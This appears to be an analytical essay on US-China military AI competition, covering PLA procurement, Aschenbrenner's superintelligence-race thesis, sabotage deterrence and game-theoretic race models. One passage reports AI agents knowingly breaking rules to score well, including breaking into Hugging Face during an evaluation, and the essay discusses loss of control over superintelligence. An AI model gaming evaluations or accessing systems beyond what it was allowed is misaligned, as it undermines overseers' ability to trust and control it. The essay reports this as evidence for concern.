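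Even a small number of advanced chips can be useful to the PLA. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA laboratory that asked for 16 Nvidia H100s in May 2025 to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. The larger model has about 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips can hold the model and 16 can run several copies. By comparison, DeepSeek used 2,048 chips to train its V3 model, 128 times as many as the laboratory requested.

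McFaul and Bresnick argued that the PLA benefits from American chips both by buying some itself and by using models that Chinese companies train on them. The PLA's requests for those models strengthen the case for slowing the companies. But the laboratory asked for two models that anyone could already download, both much smaller than DeepSeek's best. New controls can't take those models away, and the records don't show how much the PLA would gain from better ones.

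### What is in service

China displayed ground robots, air and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft at its military parade in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. As with the drone displays Kania described, a parade can't show how autonomous the machines are. Before the parade, the Party's newspaper cited the computer simulations used for rehearsals as one example of intelligentization.

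The best evidence of routine use is in support tasks. Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage supplies, and many accounts of its use in education and training. They found only conceptual discussion in the PLA publications of faster targeting and cooperation between autonomous machines, and no sign of working applications. They noted one later exception, a January 2026 state television programme about drone tests at the National University of Defense Technology. It reported that one operator could control more than 200 drones, which divided tasks among themselves. Even if the report is accurate, these were trials by researchers, with no enemy jamming the signals.

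### Two readings of the same evidence

Analysts who think the PLA is advancing quickly can point to its growing number of contracts and wide range of experiments. Probasco and colleagues concluded that Beijing was backing its words with "concrete steps in technology acquisition", though they had no information on how well the systems performed. Short deadlines could also help the PLA find out early what works.

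A more sceptical reading is that the PLA expects too much of AI and mostly follows the United States. Wang and colleagues found that the PLA's interests "do not differ markedly" from those of other militaries. Takagi found that PLA authors knew AI lacks suitable data and can fail in unfamiliar conditions. Some argued for pursuing it anyway, because they expected AI to create forms of war in which today's problems no longer matter. They compared these problems to the manure that 300,000 horses left in London's streets in the early twentieth century, which stopped being a problem once cars replaced horses.

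Takagi compared this hope to the theories of Giulio Douhet, an Italian strategist of the 1920s who thought bombing could win wars by itself. No country surrendered in the Second World War because of bombing alone, but aircraft still mattered enormously. The comparison is a fair warning to the PLA, but it gives the PLA's rivals little reason to relax, because an army that overestimates a technology can still become more dangerous by buying it.

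The two readings are compatible, because an army that believes it is behind has good reason to run thousands of experiments. The evidence that China is trying to build its forces around AI is much stronger than it was when the commission reported in 2021. It is still unknown whether this will give China an advantage over the US military, and most of the Chinese experts in CSET's study thought China was behind.

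### How each side cites the other

Chinese writers also use American programmes to argue for adopting AI faster. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that PLA Daily urged the military to speed up its adoption of AI after the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, which the newspaper called a "turning point" for AI in war. When Google loosened its restrictions on military AI in February 2025, an official PLA social media account warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box".

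Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, which was itself working on drone swarms, warned that AI weapons could start an arms race. They wrote that a "hegemonic country", an obvious reference to the United States, would intervene abroad more readily if it had autonomous weapons.

American analysts reason similarly. Probasco and colleagues cited the PLA's short deadlines as a reason for the Pentagon to reform its purchasing. McFaul and Bresnick used the PLA's requests to argue for tighter chip controls, just before a congressional committee discussed bills on the subject. Probasco and colleagues also wanted talks with China about using AI responsibly in military decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a simple race.

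Each side can describe the other accurately and still push it to compete harder, as Kania feared. But PLA Daily had stronger evidence, because it could cite a war in which the United States had used AI, while the Americans mostly cited requests, small contracts and trials. This difference supports the Chinese experts who think the United States is ahead.

### Does the PLA seek superintelligence?

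None of these studies shows the PLA trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Takagi found the closest thing to this in the newspaper PLA Daily, where some writers expected AI in future wars to "upgrade itself at high speed" and others mentioned a technological singularity, the point at which AI would surpass human intelligence. But they mentioned the singularity mainly to say that humans would remain in charge until it came. Takagi reported no programme or budget connected with these predictions.

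RAND's paper is more telling because it comes from researchers at a centre that studies the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most tasks. They had good reason to look for Chinese military interest in it. They found work on radar, missiles, drones and warehouses, and noted that PLA authors wrote little about AI escaping human control.

The spending supports the same conclusion. At $30,000 each, the 100,000 chips that Nvidia's spokesperson mentioned would cost $3 billion, more than five times the total value of the priced contracts that McFaul and colleagues found from a two-year period. Their data contain no classified contracts, so a secret programme could exist, but the public records give no reason to believe that one does.

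As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial developers rather than the government make China's most capable models. If anyone in China builds superintelligence, it will probably be one of those companies, and the PLA would surely want it. That possibility may justify American concern, but the evidence for it would have to come from the companies' research and computing power, not from PLA essays about future war.

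## Aschenbrenner's race to superintelligence and its critics

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people, made the best-known American case for worrying about Chinese superintelligence. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, June 2024) called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher. He argued that hundreds of millions of copies could then compress a decade of AI progress into a year, and that superintelligence would follow by the end of the 2020s. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis.

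### A lead of two or three years

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that a country that falls behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere, but that superintelligence would give "complete dominance" over everyone who lacks it. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, which also alarmed the PLA. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the US-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

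He expects superintelligence to produce a lead of that size very quickly, because billions of automated scientists would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would amount to 20 to 30 years of progress. If AI only tripled the pace, a two-year lead would amount to six years, a much less frightening gap.

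The Gulf War coalition also won with weapons it had already built in quantity and crews who had trained on them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention the sceptics' point that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would run the factories too, so production would speed up along with invention. His argument therefore needs two separate forecasts to come true, one about invention and one about production.

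Aschenbrenner expects that the country leading the race could destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they were launched, by finding its submarines or sending tiny drones to sabotage its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence designed them. If they did, China could still retaliate with nuclear weapons and would not be at America's mercy.

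### How China could catch up

In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged Chinese models no better than those of second-tier American laboratories, but he thought China could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its technology. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's AI chip delivered a third to a half of Nvidia's performance per dollar. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

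Theft worried him more. He thought a spy could pass on the key algorithms in a one-hour call, or copy a finished model's parameters, or weights. If the stolen model could do AI research, China could start its own rapid cycle of improvement without training a model first. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories, a very confident claim about something outsiders can rarely observe.

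The risk of theft weakens the case for speed, because if Chinese agents can copy whatever an American laboratory makes, working faster mostly gives them better technology to copy. Aschenbrenner accepts this and therefore wants to secure the laboratories urgently. He expected the leading laboratories to merge into a government-led project by 2027 or 2028. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics, and notes that the United States has since loosened export controls, contrary to the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

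### What the PLA thesis could add

Aschenbrenner never cites the PLA or its doctrine in his chapter on the race with China. He writes about the Communist Party's repression, China's chip factories and its spies, and he bases his case on the capabilities he expects AI to gain. He also writes as if the Party had not yet grasped the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Xi had told the PLA to speed up intelligentization seven years earlier, so Aschenbrenner clearly has a different race in mind. Drone swarms and targeting software would matter to the PLA even if superintelligence proved impossible.

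PLA writings could support Aschenbrenner's prediction that the Party will mobilize once it sees how powerful AI is becoming, because a military that already expects AI to decide wars would probably push for mobilization. But the writings can't show that anyone can build superintelligence, that a short lead would be decisive or that China is trying to build it first.

### The threat of sabotage

In March 2025, Eric Schmidt published one of the most prominent replies, *Superintelligence Strategy*, with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They agreed with Aschenbrenner that a country with sole control of superintelligence could overwhelm all others, and concluded that its rivals would try to stop it before it gained that control.

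Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed an imminent danger to their survival. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes means ranging from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on them and their power supplies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They still wanted the United States to compete in AI, including by making more chips at home, but thought a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence would invite attack.

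Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would carry out such threats. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear-armed rival over software that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A government that saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take a similar risk.

Aschenbrenner foresaw this danger and wrote that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous". He proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on its own AI. But China would have to trust a country that was about to become unbeatable, just when an attack on American data centres was its last chance to prevent that.

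### The case for mutual restraint

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind the race and argue that these assumptions make racing dangerous. A machine that could defeat any army would put its makers in mortal danger if they lost control of it. If it improved fast enough to give one country a decisive lead, its makers would have very little time to work out how to control it. And the few people in charge of it would gain as much power over other Americans as over China.

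The worry about loss of control now has practical as well as theoretical support. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI systems knowingly break rules to score well, citing OpenAI's agents, which broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a July 2026 evaluation.

Katzke and Futerman admit that a rational government might race anyway. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20% chance that China builds it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they would build it. But if an inspection agreement cut the chance of China building it to 5%, holding back would be safer. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could detect a project that large through its energy use and supply chains.

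They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table appears to swap these last two numbers, but their explanation requires this order.)

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better if *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11%. If racing while the rival holds back were worth 9 points instead of 2, *p* would have to exceed 50%. If it were worth more than 10, each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did.

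The argument depends on how much a country would gain by winning alone. Aschenbrenner thinks a winner with enough time could keep superintelligence under control. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because a country that cheated and gained a few months could gain a decisive advantage. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. This is a serious objection to a treaty signed just before superintelligence arrives, but a weaker one to a treaty signed early, when a country that cheated would still need years of visible construction.

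### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the pressure on competing AI teams to cut corners on safety. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus caution wins. The winner's caution is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, it causes a disaster and every team's payoff is 0.

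A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. When *e* is 1, the team considers losing to the rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses caution *s*, the rival can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*, which is also roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The rival has no reason to cut its caution further as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − *d*, which means that *s* can be at most *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore be more cautious if its lead is larger or enmity is lower. The chance of disaster is 1 − *d*/*e*, or zero if *d* is at least as large as *e*.

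| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 40% |

These figures support Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead improves safety. He wants a lead of about two years, so that developers can stop for six months at a critical point or use much of their computing power for safety research. Defenders of chip controls can argue that a wider lead allows more caution, but the controls may also increase enmity. If they doubled both the lead, from 0.2 to 0.4, and enmity, from 0.5 to 1, the risk would stay at 60%.

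The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which nobody can steal, sabotage or make agreements. It also assumes that more caution always reduces speed at the same rate.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding more teams to an AI race can increase the danger. This applies to the United States, where a laboratory's closest rivals are usually other American laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another, so even a two-year lead over China would not by itself let any of them slow down. Aschenbrenner's national project would end this competition by merging them, but they remain separate companies.

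### Toner on regulation

Some American executives argued that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. Schmidt claimed in 2021 that regulation wasn't stopping China, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned the Senate in May 2023 that rules might slow American companies enough for China to make faster progress. Helen Toner, a CSET researcher then on OpenAI's board, replied that year with Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*.

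Chinese researchers had said that China's language models were at least two or three years behind. The models also relied heavily on foreign research and Nvidia chips. Chinese developers already faced stricter rules than American ones, and a draft regulation would have made them check that their training data was true.

Toner, Xiao and Ding agreed that a regulatory crackdown that crippled American AI while Chinese companies flourished would harm the United States, and they acknowledged that China might improve. They concluded only that fear of China should not stop Washington from regulating.

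The gap they described has since shrunk to months. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with "formidable" systems. Chinese regulation may not remain a handicap either. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that Beijing shifts between prioritizing control and prioritizing growth depending on how it sees its technology and economy.

There is still a good case that the United States can adopt safety rules without losing its lead over China. American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs. If the American companies used a tenth of theirs for safety, they would still have more than six times the Chinese companies' total left for everything else. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* supports safety rules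 and also calls for preserving this advantage and guarding American secrets.

Lower standards could also hurt the United States directly. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that rushing unreliable AI into military systems and infrastructure could cause deadly mistakes and give adversaries weaknesses to exploit.

Rendall and colleagues cite Toner's August 2026 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times for the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. One can hold that view and still want the United States to lead, but a lead that spies can erase won't provide much time to work on safety.

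### Can talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could do harm even if there were no race, because it encourages haste and discourages cooperation. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, and that American claims that it was could help bring such a race about. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

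In 2021, the defence analyst Paul Scharre made the narrower objection that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, in which rivals increase their military spending unusually fast in response to each other. He still worried that competition would tempt armed forces to use unsafe systems.

The PLA's response to the Third Offset shows that American talk can influence Chinese plans. But Chinese companies would compete to build better models even if nobody in Washington mentioned a race, because they want customers. Aschenbrenner expects rapid progress and soaring revenues to alert Beijing anyway.

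The critics have a stronger case on superintelligence, because there is little sign of a Chinese state programme for the United States to respond to. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission nevertheless recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Chinese leaders would find such a programme hard to ignore if Congress funded it.

### Positions in late 2026

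American leaders still talk about winning. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and an August 2026 statement by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg supporting steps to "slow geopolitical rivals". Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on safety both alone and with other countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence.

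Without such an agreement, China's progress limits how long American companies could pause without losing their lead. In October, Schmidt estimated that lead at about six months, a quarter of what Aschenbrenner wanted. A six-month pause, which Aschenbrenner thought might be necessary, would use up all of it. In a longer pause, American companies would fall behind unless Chinese laboratories paused too.
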